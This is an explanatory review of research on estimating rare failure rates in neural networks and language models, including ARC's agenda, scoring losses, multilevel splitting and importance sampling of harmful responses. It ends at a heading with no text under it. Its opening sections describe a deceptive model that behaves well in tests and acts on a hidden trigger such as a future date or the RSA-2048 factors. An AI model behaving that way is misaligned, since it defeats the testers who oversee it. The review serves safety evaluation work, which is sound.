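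ARC's motivating case is a deceptive model that behaves well during tests and waits for a real opportunity to cause harm. Hilton imagines a model that changes its behavior once it concludes that the year is 2032. Testers could put new dates on old news articles, but a capable model might notice the inconsistencies. Hilton suggests filling in details such as the president's name at random, so that a few of the possible articles are convincing. Testers would be unlikely to draw one of those, but an estimator that examines the network might discover that three neurons, each responding to a different clue, would together trigger the harmful behavior.

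The Alignment Research Center's research agenda, written by Mark Xu, argues that such an estimate could be useful without being accurate. A benign model has almost no chance of causing a complicated catastrophe by accident. A deceptive model will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity and cause one deliberately, so its failure rate should be much higher, even if still tiny. The agenda acknowledges that this argument fails if the judge raises false alarms more often than the deceptive model makes such mistakes.

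ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives an example of how knowing a problem's structure can reduce the number of runs needed. Suppose the judge reports a catastrophe only if three conditions hold, each with a probability of one in a million, and the tester knows they are independent. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10^−18. Plain sampling would need about 10^18 runs, while ARC estimates that measuring the three probabilities separately would take roughly 3 million.

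That figure is too optimistic. With a million runs per condition, each condition is expected to occur once, so there is a 75% chance that at least one never occurs and the estimated product is zero. With 100 million runs per condition, the product has a relative standard error of about 17%. This is still far fewer than 10^18 runs, but the estimate is valid only if the conditions are independent.

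### The skeptics

David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC as a theoretical researcher for a little more than a year, explains in *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* why he became skeptical of the agenda. One of his objections concerns independence. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability that a prompt has all three is 8 in a trillion. If the same prompts tend to have all three, it could be as high as 2 in 10,000, which is 25 million times higher. How often the properties coincide depends on what people write, so even a perfect analysis of the model might not reveal it.

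ARC's usual answer is that an estimator needs to know only as much about such patterns as the model itself does. Matolcsi replies that, after a year of trying, he still could not explain what that means. He also doubts that anyone could estimate how often ChatGPT would end a reply to ten random words with a specific threat, because too many different stories could lead to it.

A deceptive model might also choose a trigger that no test distribution covers. Matolcsi borrows an example from Paul Christiano, whose theoretical agenda he worked on at ARC, of a model that behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Any distribution the testers write down would give the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the failure probability would be too small to act on. He considers the 2024 experiment a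 negative but inconclusive result for ARC's approach, because the method based on ARC's ideas performed worse than importance sampling. He is more hopeful about training models to lower such estimates, without treating the estimates as real probabilities.

Xu's agenda proposes describing the activity in each layer of a network with a simple distribution, such as a bell curve, and using it to work out the distribution in the next layer. Commenters pointed out that similar methods for proving that image classifiers resist attack tend to give very weak guarantees. Xu answered that those methods compute guaranteed limits, which widen quickly from layer to layer, while ARC wants only a best guess. He conceded that it is therefore hard to know whether the guess is reasonable, especially once developers train a model to lower the estimate. This is a serious weakness for a regulator, because a best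 guess has no confidence level.

Another commenter noted that the judge might itself be a large model that reasons at length, so errors would build up over far more layers than the original model has. Xu hopes to find estimates that don't get much worse with length, since the model's own reasoning doesn't get much worse with length. But he agreed that the whole plan was not that likely to work as hoped.

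The agenda describes a simple network on which the layer-by-layer method fails. The first layer computes a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and the second computes it again and checks that the answers match, which they always do. A method that doesn't keep track of how the first answer was computed treats the two answers as independent coin flips and estimates a 50% chance of a match.

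### The matching sampling principle

Since 2025 ARC has worked toward a more specific goal. It conjectures that, for any type of neural network, some estimator can do at least as well as plain sampling with N runs, in about the same computing time. The estimator may use an explanation of the network's structure that is not much longer than the network. ARC calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle.

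The estimator must also be "mechanistic", a term ARC has not formally defined. Roughly, it must deduce its answer from the network's structure and may not assume that untested inputs behave like tested ones. Suppose its analysis suggests an average output of zero, but it then tries 100 of the 2^n possible inputs and gets an output of 1 each time. Plain sampling would estimate the average output as 1. A mechanistic estimator would answer 100/2^n, because the tested outputs don't change its estimate of zero for the other inputs. If the output is always 1, ARC believes that a short explanation exists, and the estimator should use it.

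The principle measures accuracy by squared error, so it has the same weakness as an absolute margin. When failures are rare, an estimator that always returns zero is accurate enough. Its squared error is p², which is smaller than plain sampling's expected squared error of p(1 − p)/N whenever p is below about 1/N. ARC hopes that an estimator that matches sampling on every network will do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have more structure to exploit, but the principle doesn't guarantee this.

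### What works on random networks

ARC has since beaten sampling in a simple case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wilson Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studied multilayer perceptrons, which are layered networks much simpler than language models. The weights were random, as they are before training, and the inputs were random numbers from a bell curve.

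Their method starts with the known distribution of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes it, without running the network on any input. It tracks averages, variances, correlations and, in the more accurate versions, further numbers that describe departures from a bell curve. For networks of a fixed depth, they proved that the best version needs less computation than sampling to reach a given small error, by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers networks with polynomial activation functions, but the experiments used a more common kind.

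The rare-event test measured how often a value inside the network exceeded a high threshold. The method used about as much computation as 5,695 sample runs. Its relative error was under 30% for probabilities of about 1 in 570,000, which is 100 times lower than 1 in 5,695. Plain sampling would need about 6 million runs to match that. The method still beat the alternatives for probabilities nearly 10,000 times lower than 1 in 5,695. These errors are averages over many random networks, so they don't bound the error for any single network.

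The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. At a width of 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and by 10 to 100 with four. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* says the current software often takes longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously optimized it.

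Training is the larger obstacle. In a random network, the departures from a bell curve that the method ignores are small, but training can make some of them important. The method would then need information about which ones matter. ARC compares its result to the first step of a proof by induction and expects the next step to be much harder. Even very small trained networks are difficult to explain. *AlgZoo*, ARC's collection of such networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, provides challenging test cases for researchers who want to understand completely how a network works.

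*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by a researcher at ARC, also gives a partial answer to Matolcsi's point about real prompts. Testers could use samples to learn how often people ask for homework help, since nobody has optimized the world to fool them. They would keep the stricter, mechanistic analysis for the model, which training may have shaped to look good. The overview says that ARC has spent very little time on this problem. It adds that ARC does not yet fully understand a single nontrivial example of finding the structure in a trained network and using it in an estimate, and that continued failure to do so would be "a huge red flag".

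## Scoring estimators between absolute and relative error

Researchers rank estimators by their average loss, where the loss is zero when an estimate p̂ equals the true rate p and grows as they move apart. The choice of loss function can therefore change which method ranks first. Wu and Hilton corrected every estimate using known answers, scored the results with a loss based on ratios, and found that importance sampling beat QLD, which recombines a model's internal numbers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, scored the same methods on the same small models without the correction. They found that QLD beat importance sampling, and that whether QLD beat their own new method depended on the loss.

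### From squared error to ratios

Squared error, (p̂ − p)², measures absolute error, so it is barely affected by mistakes about tiny probabilities. Suppose an estimate for a one-in-a-billion token is ten times too high and an estimate for a one-in-100,000 token is 10% too high. The second estimate's squared error is about 12,000 times as large as the first's.

Wu and Hilton's main score was the Itakura–Saito loss, which comes from 1960s research on speech transmission:

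p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1.

The loss depends only on the ratio of the true value to the estimate. For a tenfold underestimate, the ratio is 10 and the loss is 10 − 2.3 − 1 = 6.7. For a tenfold overestimate, the ratio is 0.1 and the loss is 0.1 + 2.3 − 1 = 1.4. The gap widens with larger errors, and at a factor of a thousand the loss is 992 for an underestimate and 5.9 for an overestimate. As the estimate approaches zero, the ratio grows without limit, so an estimate of zero has infinite loss. A single zero estimate therefore makes a method's average loss infinite, which is why Wu and Hilton needed their correction.

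They also reported log-squared error, (ln p̂ − ln p)², which is 5.3 for a tenfold mistake in either direction. It is also infinite when the estimate is zero, and it can favor an estimate that is too low. Suppose a tester thinks a rate is equally likely to be 1 or 100 in a million. The average, 50.5 in a million, correctly forecasts the expected number of failures and has the lowest expected squared error and Itakura–Saito loss, but expected log-squared error is lowest at 10 in a million. Statisticians call a loss "proper" if reporting the average of one's beliefs always gives the lowest expected loss, so log-squared error is not proper.

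Economists face a related problem when they score forecasts of market volatility, because they can't observe the true volatility and have to use a noisy measurement of it. Patton (2004), in *Volatility Forecast Comparison Using Imperfect Volatility Proxies*, worked out which losses still rank forecasts correctly when the measurement is noisy but right on average. Squared error and a loss called QLIKE both do. QLIKE differs from Itakura–Saito only by terms that don't involve the forecast. With other losses, and squared daily returns as the measurement, the best-scoring forecast ranged from about a quarter of the true variance to three times it, depending on the loss. *Volatility prediction comparison via robust volatility proxies* (2021) cites Patton's further result that, among the losses that rank forecasts correctly despite the noise, only squared error depends solely on the difference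 between forecast and measurement, and only QLIKE depends solely on their ratio.

### A loss with adjustable asymmetry

Parulekar and Liu's Shifted-Power Bregman (SPB) loss includes both of these as special cases. It adds up a cost along the path from the true rate to the estimate:

B = ∫ (t − p)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = p to t = p̂.

*Of Quantiles and Expectiles* (2015) shows that losses of this kind are mixtures of simple losses, each tied to a decision threshold. Each t in the integral can therefore be read as a possible limit for release. The estimate leads to the wrong decision only if the limit lies between the true rate and the estimate. The loss for that limit is then the distance from the limit to the true rate, multiplied by a weight, (t + ε)^(−α), for how much that limit matters.

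The number α sets how quickly the weight rises as the limit approaches zero. At α = 0, every limit has the same weight, and the loss is half the squared error. At α = 2 with no shift (ε = 0), the loss is the Itakura–Saito loss.

To see how the loss depends on the size of the true rate, set ε to zero and suppose the estimate is m times too high. Substituting t = pu turns t − p into p(u − 1), the weight into p^(−α)u^(−α) and dt into p du, so

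B = p^(2−α) ∫ (u − 1)u^(−α) du, from u = 1 to u = m.

The integral depends only on m, and the true rate appears only in the factor p^(2−α). For a fixed relative error, as p falls, the loss shrinks in proportion to p² at α = 0 and to √p at α = 1.5, and it stays constant at α = 2. Audio researchers call this family the β-divergence, with β = 2 − α. *Nonnegative Tucker Decomposition with Beta-divergence for Music Structure Analysis of Audio Signals* (2021) notes that with any β above zero, an analysis relies more on the largest values and is less precise about the quiet parts of a recording.

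For an estimate that is m times too low, the same steps give an integral with u^(α−3) in place of u^(−α). The two are equal when α = 1.5, so at that value mistakes by the same factor cost the same in either direction. At higher values underestimates cost more. Parulekar and Liu suggest settings for four purposes. The last column, calculated with ε = 0, shows how many times as much a tenfold underestimate costs as a tenfold overestimate:

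| Purpose | α | γ (rarity premium) | Underestimate relative to overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing methods | 1.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Product safety oversight | 1.7 to 2.2 | 0 | 1.9 to 8.9 |
| Stress testing on very rare events | 1.5 to 2.5 | 0.5 to 1 | 1 to 22 |
| Catastrophic-risk audit | 3 to 6 | 1 to 2 | 100 to 350,000 |

The range for a catastrophic-risk audit is too wide to help much in choosing α. Parulekar and Liu also describe a better method, which starts from the ratio of the penalties for underestimating and overestimating. A tester who wants to penalize a tenfold underestimate ten times as much as a tenfold overestimate needs an α of about 2.24.

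The factor p^(2−α) is a problem when researchers average over many tokens, because at α = 1.5 the same relative error adds 100 times as much to the loss on a one-in-100,000 token as on a one-in-a-billion token. Parulekar and Liu therefore multiply each token's loss by p^(α−2−γ). With γ = 0, the weight cancels the factor, and a token's rarity no longer affects its share of the average. With γ = 1, a token that is ten times rarer counts ten times as much. The weight doesn't depend on the estimate, so the true rate is still the best estimate for every token. But computing the weight requires the true rates, which researchers have only in a benchmark.

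### The shift as an absolute floor

Without the shift, a zero estimate has infinite loss whenever α is 1 or more. The shift limits the weight to ε^(−α), which makes the loss finite, but its size then depends on the researcher's choice of ε. At α = 2, the loss for a zero estimate is approximately p/ε. With the value of ε Parulekar and Liu used, 3.3 × 10^(−13), the loss is about 3,000 for a one-in-a-billion token and 30 million for a one-in-100,000 token. When they varied ε over four orders of magnitude, the losses of the methods that often returned zero fell steeply as ε grew.

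With the shift, the loss responds to relative error when t is far above ε, because the weight is close to t^(−α). When t is far below ε, the weight is nearly constant and the loss is close to squared error, an absolute measure. Judging from the formula, ε resembles the crossover rate in Chen's combined margin in this respect. However, Parulekar and Liu introduce ε only to keep the loss finite, and they keep it hundreds or thousands of times below the smallest true rate. They warn that a larger value would destroy the relative scale.

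A regulator might want a larger value for that reason. If rates far below one in 10 million are harmless, the regulator could set ε to one in 10 million, with α = 2. The penalty for a tenfold overestimate is then 1.39 when the true rate is one in 100,000, almost the full 1.40, but only 0.0035 when the true rate is one in a billion.

### Multilevel splitting

Parulekar and Liu's new estimator adapts multilevel splitting, a method from 1950s particle physics. It replaces one very rare event with a series of fairly common ones. The tester needs a score S that shows how close an input comes to causing a failure, with a failure at S ≥ 0, and a series of rising levels L₁, L₂ and so on up to zero. Then

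P(S ≥ 0) = P(S ≥ L₁) × P(S ≥ L₂ given S ≥ L₁) × … × P(S ≥ 0 given the level before it).

The adaptive version chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw a few thousand inputs and score them.
2. Set the level so that a fixed share of them, say a tenth, reach it.
3. Discard the rest and copy the survivors until the population is back to full size.
4. Move each copy at random many times, rejecting any move that takes it below the level.
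5. Repeat until the level reaches zero, then multiply the shares.

Six rounds with a share of one tenth give an estimate of one in a million. Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset (2014) proved in *Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* that the estimate is right on average if the random moves amount to fresh, independent draws from above the level. Under the same condition, Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela (2015) showed in *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* that the relative standard error is about √(ln(1/p)/n) for a failure rate p and a large population of n inputs. With 2,000 inputs, that is 8% for a rate of one in a million and 10% for one in a billion. In plain testing with a fixed number of trials, the relative error would be 32 times larger at one in a billion than at one in a million.

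Webb, Rainforth and colleagues applied splitting to neural networks in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (2018). They began with a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had shown that the network could fail 172 of the 500 properties it should satisfy. Splitting found a failure for all 172, typically in about three seconds each. Plain sampling took about three minutes per property, with 10 billion samples, and missed the eight rarest. They also estimated how often a small random change to a picture changes an image classifier's answer. On a network with about 2 million parameters, splitting agreed with plain sampling where both were feasible and took 5 to 15 minutes instead of an hour.

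If no failure exists, the levels keep rising slowly without end. Webb and colleagues therefore stop once the running estimate falls below a chosen minimum, which was e^(−250) in one experiment, and report zero. They also warn that the method suits failures that happen by chance, because an adversary needs only one bad input, even if its probability is below the minimum.

### Splitting inside a language model

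Small random changes are easy to make to pixels but not to words, so Parulekar and Liu instead change the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it computes its output. Their method, Gradient Activation Adaptive Multilevel Splitting (GA-AMLS), records the last-layer activations for 65,536 ordinary inputs, rescales them and models them with a Student-t distribution, which resembles a bell curve but makes extreme values more common. It then runs the splitting procedure on 2,000 sets of activations. The score is the target token's logit minus the highest other logit.

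Every set makes 900 moves at each level. A gradient steers the moves only toward typical activations, while the rising levels push the population toward the target token. Webb and colleagues had suggested gradient-guided moves as an improvement on their random moves.

GA-AMLS can therefore give a positive estimate without finding any text that produces the token, but some of the activations it reaches may not correspond to any text. It also takes 300 to 400 times as long per token as QLD.

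### How the ranking reverses

The table gives average SPB losses over the benchmark's eight input distributions, with no rarity premium. ITGIS and MHIS are the importance samplers.

| Method | α = 1.5, 1 layer | α = 1.5, 2 layers | α = 1.5, 4 layers | α = 2, 1 layer | α = 2, 2 layers | α = 2, 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 | 312,000 | 285,000 | 279,000 |
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 | 83,800 | 338,000 | 538,000 |
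| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 | 7.9 | 2,017 | 857 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 | 670 | 20,500 | 4,547 |

With symmetric scoring, GA-AMLS wins on two models and roughly ties with QLD on the third. It also beats QLD on all three by log-squared error. When the score penalizes underestimates more, QLD wins on all three models, because most of its errors are overestimates. The importance samplers do badly on both scores because they often return zero.

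Part of the difference from Wu and Hilton's ranking comes from their correction, which removed the zeros and could also shrink estimates that were consistently too high. Parulekar and Liu also fixed a bug in the public QLD code, which improved QLD's results.

Economists have seen similar reversals. *Predicting Realized Variance Out of Sample* (2025) points out that QLIKE favors forecasts that err high. *Volatility forecasts, proxies and loss functions* (Reschenhofer, Mangat and Stark, 2020) shows that two loss functions that are robust to noise can produce completely contradictory rankings of forecasts.

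The losses are also large. On the one-layer model at α = 1.5, GA-AMLS's average loss equals that of a single estimate off by a factor of about 110, and QLD's equals that of an estimate about 1,270 times too high. A few very bad estimates may account for much of these averages, but neither method is close to the 10% to 50% margins that McGrath and Burke recommend.

The asymmetric score is lenient toward overestimates. After 65,536 plain trials without a failure, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 46 in a million. If a tester reported that bound for every token, the average loss at α = 2 would be about 5.7, given the spread of true probabilities in the benchmark. That is lower than QLD's loss on all three models. At α = 1.5 the average loss would be about 105, worse than QLD and GA-AMLS but still better than both importance samplers. A method can therefore get the best asymmetric score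 without distinguishing a one-in-a-billion token from one that is 10,000 times more common.

### Prior mismatch and noisy answers

The theory behind splitting guarantees only that GA-AMLS is right on average for the fitted distribution it samples from. If real activations have heavier tails or tend to become extreme together, the estimate can be far too low, however long the method runs. Parulekar and Liu tested this on 12 tokens from each of three input distributions. On hexadecimal strings, 92% of the estimates were at least a thousandfold too low when they fitted a normal distribution. This fell to 8%, or one token in 12, with their default Student-t distribution, and to zero with a heavier-tailed one. Estimates for the other two input distributions were much less sensitive to the choice of fitted distribution.

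They chose the Student-t distribution by testing it on more common tokens. As with Wu and Hilton's temperatures, a choice that works for fairly rare failures may not work for much rarer ones.

Parulekar and Liu ran GA-AMLS and QLD five times on each of 264 tokens, and differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variance in the errors in any setting. An error bar based on repeated runs would therefore be narrow even when the estimate is wrong by orders of magnitude.

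The benchmark's true probabilities are also imprecise for the rarest tokens, which appeared about five times in the brute-force runs. At α = 1.5, GA-AMLS's lead is largest on tokens that appeared 5 to 19 times, where its losses are about 18, against 95 to 139 for QLD. Noise alone can't explain the lead, because GA-AMLS also has lower losses on all three models for tokens that appeared 50 to 199 times, whose probabilities have a standard error of at most 14%. But on tokens that appeared at least 2,000 times, QLD has lower losses on the two larger models, at 15 and 10 against 89 and 31 for GA-AMLS. Without the tokens that appeared fewer than 20 times, GA-AMLS no longer leads on every model.

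Patton's result about noisy measurements doesn't fully hold for these scores, because the weight that cancels the effect of rarity is also computed from the noisy probability. At α = 1.5 and about four expected appearances, the best-scoring estimate is therefore roughly 10% below the true probability. This distortion is negligible compared with the methods' errors.

### A high estimate or an explicit margin?

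Parulekar and Liu suggest that a conservative audit of catastrophic risks may prefer a method that errs high. This is reasonable if false alarms do little harm and the method reliably errs high, but QLD does not reliably err high. On hexadecimal strings in the two-layer model, its average loss at α = 2 was 14,600. Overestimating a one-in-a-billion probability cannot produce a loss above about 20 on this scale, so QLD must have badly underestimated at least one token's probability. A single estimate of zero for a token with a probability near one in a million would be enough to produce that average.

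Even a reliable upward bias would be hard to use if nobody knew its size. QLD's overestimates are largest for the rarest events, so a regulator couldn't tell whether a high estimate reflects a dangerous model or just a very rare failure. An accurate estimate with an explicit margin separates the evidence from the caution, and a regulator who wants more caution can widen the margin.

Any such margin for GA-AMLS would still be too wide to be useful. Across ten combinations of model and input distribution, the standard deviation of its errors between tokens ranged from 0.7 to 3.1 orders of magnitude. Even if those errors were normally distributed around zero, a 95% upper margin would have to multiply the estimate by 14 in the best case and by about 126,000 in the worst. Parulekar and Liu describe their estimates as diagnostic evidence, not certified bounds. For a release decision, the rule-of-three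 bound of 46 in a million is safer than either method's estimate because its 95% confidence doesn't depend on an accurate model of the activations.

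## Estimating rare harmful responses in full-size language models

In ARC's experiment on small models, only the inputs were random, and a failure was a single token. A chatbot's answers are random too, and a harmful one may be hundreds of tokens long. But a language model writes one token at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. A tester who can see those probabilities can find the exact probability of a whole response by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens. The tester can therefore fix the prompt, draw responses from an altered model that fails more often, and reweight them to estimate the original model's elicitation probability, its chance of failing on that prompt.

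### Reweighting whole responses

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied this idea to open models that people actually use. Let p(x) be the probability that the original model gives response x to the prompt, and q(x) the probability that the altered model does. For k responses drawn from the altered model, the estimate is

(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

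where h is 1 if the judge flags the response as harmful and 0 otherwise. As with reweighted inputs, the estimate is unbiased if the altered model can write every harmful response that the original can.

The altered model is a less safe version of the model under test. It should fail often, but its harmful answers should resemble those the original would give, because otherwise the weights become very uneven. Angell and colleagues bring it closer to the original by blending the two models' probabilities for each token and by letting the original model finish the response after a set number of tokens.

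Both steps limit the weights. If the original model supplies half of the blend, the ratio p/q for one token can't exceed 2. Once the original model takes over, every later ratio is 1. If it takes over after ten tokens, no response can have a weight above 2¹⁰, or 1,024. Angell and colleagues choose the settings in a pilot on 10% of the prompts and then use the same altered model for all of them.

### Failures that appear after thousands of attempts

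They tested five models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark, without any jailbreaks. For each request they took the model's single most predictable answer, then sampled 10,000 answers at random. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer:

| Model | One predictable answer | 10,000 random answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
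| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The judge, a small language model, may have caused some of the increase. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 50,000, that alone would produce Olmo's 17.9%. Llama-3.1-8B's 74% would require a false alarm rate about seven times as high, so it is harder to explain by false alarms alone.

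The elicitation probability also depends heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. For one request, they estimated Phi-4's probability of a harmful answer at 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 0.15% with the most harmful rephrasing. Plain sampling supported the high estimates. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request 100 times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their worst rephrasings. Plain sampling can't support the estimate of 5 in a trillion, which came from about 1,000 responses. An estimate that low may mean that all the harmful answers the altered model wrote were ones Phi-4 would almost never give.

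### Checking the reported savings

Angell and colleagues report that their method matches plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. That range comes from comparing 500 to 1,000 responses from the altered model with a reference of 10,000 from the original. The test is fair for a request that fails 1% of the time, because the reference contains about 100 failures. If the request fails 0.1% of the time, the reference contains only about ten, and the 95% interval for the failure rate runs from 0.05% to 0.18%.

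At a rate of one in 10,000, the lowest nonzero value a reference can take, the comparison is unreliable because the reference has one expected failure and a relative standard error of 100%. Angell and colleagues exclude requests whose reference is zero. If the true rate is one in 100,000, about 90% of references are zero and drop out, and nearly all the rest equal one in 10,000, so a perfect estimate would look ten times too low. Angell and colleagues also raise every estimate below one in a million to that value, so an estimate of zero produces a finite error.

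The evidence therefore supports a 10- to 20-fold saving in samples for failure rates of about 0.1% and above. For rarer failures, it shows that the method often gives a positive estimate where 500 plain samples would almost always give zero. The sample count also excludes the pilot.

Angell and colleagues ran a smaller test on 20 leading questions that test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and 20 that invite made-up facts. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer of the two. The test did not include multi-turn conversations or models that reason before answering.

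### When a few responses carry all the weight

The main danger is weight collapse, in which a few responses with large weights determine the whole estimate. Testers look for it with the effective sample size,

(Σw)²/Σw²,

where the sums run over the weights w of the observed failures. If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of failures. If one weight dwarfs the rest, it is close to 1.

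Suppose a tester draws 1,000 responses from an altered model that fails about 10% of the time:

| Result | Weights of the failures | Estimated rate | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even weights | 100 at 0.001 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| One heavy failure | 99 at 0.0001, one at 0.0901 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.2 |
| Heavy failure missing | 99 at 0.0001 | 1 in 100,000 | 99 |

In the middle row, the low effective sample size correctly indicates that the estimate depends on one response. The bottom row shows a test of the same altered model that happened to miss the heavy kind of failure. If that kind of failure appears once in 1,000 draws on average, 37% of tests will miss it. Those tests underestimate the rate by a factor of ten despite having a high effective sample size.

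Yang and colleagues split the error into two parts. If r is the share of the altered model's responses that fail, and v is the variance of the failures' weights divided by the square of their average, the relative variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [(1 − r)/r + v/r].

The first term is large when the altered model rarely fails, and the second is large when its failures have uneven weights. With r = 10%, even weights and 1,000 responses, the relative standard error is 9.5%. With the weights in the middle row, v is about 80 and the relative standard error rises to 90%. A tester can estimate v only from failures that appear, so Yang and colleagues warn that a high effective sample size doesn't show that the altered model covers every kind of failure.

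Longer responses make weight collapse more likely because each weight is the product of one ratio per token. Suppose the logarithms of the ratios vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, so that a typical ratio differs from 1 by about 20%. The effective sample size is then about e^(−0.04T) times the number of failures, where T is the number of tokens. That is 67% of the number of failures for 10 tokens, 1.8% for 100 and two in a billion for 500. Real ratios aren't independent, but this shows why Angell and colleagues switch to the original model early. In a conversation with several turns, the weights of all the turns multiply too.

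Long responses can also fail in more ways. A single line of code may have only one insecure version, while a whole function can contain flaws that the altered model never writes.

### Training a model to fail in the right proportions

Yang and colleagues' method, Iterative Unalignment, trains a copy of the model to produce the failure more often, with a penalty for moving away from the original. The penalty increases when the observed weights become too uneven. Unlike Angell and colleagues' method, it needs no examples of the failure, but it does need a training signal that rises as the model gets closer to failing. If the signal doesn't capture one kind of failure, the penalty can't correct for that.

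To check estimates as low as one in a billion, Yang and colleagues chose failures whose true rates they could calculate with little compute. Most were the appearance of a particular token in a response of 10 to 50 tokens. They added up the probability that the model assigned to the token at each step, so every ordinary response contributed to the reference rate, even if the token never appeared. The relative standard error was about 1% for the rarest tokens.

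Their error measure is the 95th percentile of the error in orders of magnitude, so a score of 1 means that 95% of estimates are within a factor of ten. An estimate of zero counts as infinitely wrong. They rejected average squared relative error because it penalizes underestimates too little. By squared relative error, their method improved most over plain sampling on a token for which its estimates were worst, because nearly all of them were far too low.

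In 50-token responses from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, the trained copy needed about 1,100 responses to score 1 for tokens with rates between one in 100 million and one in 10 million, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Including training, the trained copy reduced computing time by a factor of about 950. With 128 responses per estimate, 95% of estimates for the rarest tokens were within a factor of about 15.

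The method takes more computing than plain sampling when failures are common. It took about 60 times as much for one three-word sequence with a probability of 0.26%. For the rarest sequence tested, with a probability of about one in 800,000, it reduced computing by a factor of 35. When the three words could appear in any order, the largest reduction was a factor of 11, because the copy had to cover every order.

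The method has one advantage in these tests, because the probability of a token is an ideal training signal for that token's appearance. Most harmful behavior has no such signal. Yang and colleagues suggest using a necessary step, such as an agent issuing a delete command, as a proxy for destroying data without permission. In their preliminary experiments with imperfect signals, errors grew as the signal matched the behavior less closely.

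### Steering by a score

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, avoid products of token ratios altogether. They give each response a score φ and define a series of tilted distributions, in which the probability of a response is proportional to

e^(−λφ) p(x).

The value of λ sets how strongly a tilted distribution favors high or low scores. To sample from a tilted distribution, the sampler cuts the current response at a random point, lets the original model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result according to its score. The method then combines the responses from all the distributions using weights. The original probability p(x) cancels out of these weights, which depend only on the score, so they don't compound over the tokens of a long response. Outside researchers could therefore use the method without seeing token probabilities,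 if the developer lets them have the model continue a partial response.

Dorman and colleagues studied how often TinyStories-8M, a model trained on children's stories, writes 100-token stories that score as very hard to read on a standard readability formula. According to the lay summary of *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, 8 million generations were enough to study completions with an estimated probability of one in 100 trillion, which is too low to check by plain sampling.

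They compute 96% intervals by resampling whole chains of responses, and judge the intervals by their width relative to the estimate. In the tails, these intervals are much narrower than those from plain sampling. But doubling the length of the chains changed some tail estimates by nearly 100%, so they claim only that the results are probably of the right order of magnitude. They also advise care in treating the intervals as having a stated coverage.

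A steered search also finds outputs that the score rates wrongly. Some of the "hardest" stories were long strings of repeated syllables, such as "Trurururu", which the formula counts as very long words. A harm score with similar faults would steer the search toward harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags.

The method needs a score that changes gradually as a response approaches failure. Yang and colleagues tested it on their single-token failures with 38% more computing than their own method used, and it found no failures with probabilities below about one in 100,000.

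### Spending more attempts on promising beginnings

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, draw every token from the original model. At several points they pause all the partial responses and group similar ones. They copy some responses in small, promising groups and drop some in crowded ones, much as multilevel splitting does. Each group keeps its total weight. If 10 of 1,000 partial responses look promising and the tester expands them to 500, the group still represents 1% of the probability, and each copy has a weight of 0.00002. The estimate is the total weight of the finished responses that fail.

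This estimate is unbiased however the tester forms the groups, but bad groups make it less precise. For toxic stories from a TinyStories model, with a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000, random groups were less than a fifth as efficient as plain sampling. Groups based on the harm score alone were also less efficient than plain sampling, because the first few words of a story rarely look toxic. Groups based first on the model's internal activity and later on the score were about twice as efficient as plain sampling.

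Liu and colleagues report relative errors of 1% to 4% for their best versions, but these are errors in the average of many runs. Single-run estimates had a standard deviation of more than 160% of the true rate. The reference contains only 13 failures, so its standard error is about 28%, too large to confirm an accuracy of 1%.

They also compared their method with that of Angell and colleagues on Llama-3.1-8B. With 1,024 responses, their estimate for disinformation requests was 14% too low on average, while Angell and colleagues' method was 31% too low. The comparison is weak because the altered model gave disinformation less often than the original did (2.3% of responses against 2.6%). Such a model can't reduce the number of samples needed, so this setup doesn't show what a well-tuned version could do. Plain sampling with 1,024 responses would have had a relative standard error of only 19%.

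The stronger argument for Liu and colleagues' method is that a tester can reuse its responses if the definition of failure changes. When they lowered the toxicity threshold, the reference rate for one prompt rose from 4.4 to 28.9 in 100,000. Their saved responses gave an estimate within about 1% of the new rate. The estimate from responses saved with Angell and colleagues' method was 58% too low, because the altered model's responses were concentrated on failures under the original definition.

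### Extrapolating from a less safe model

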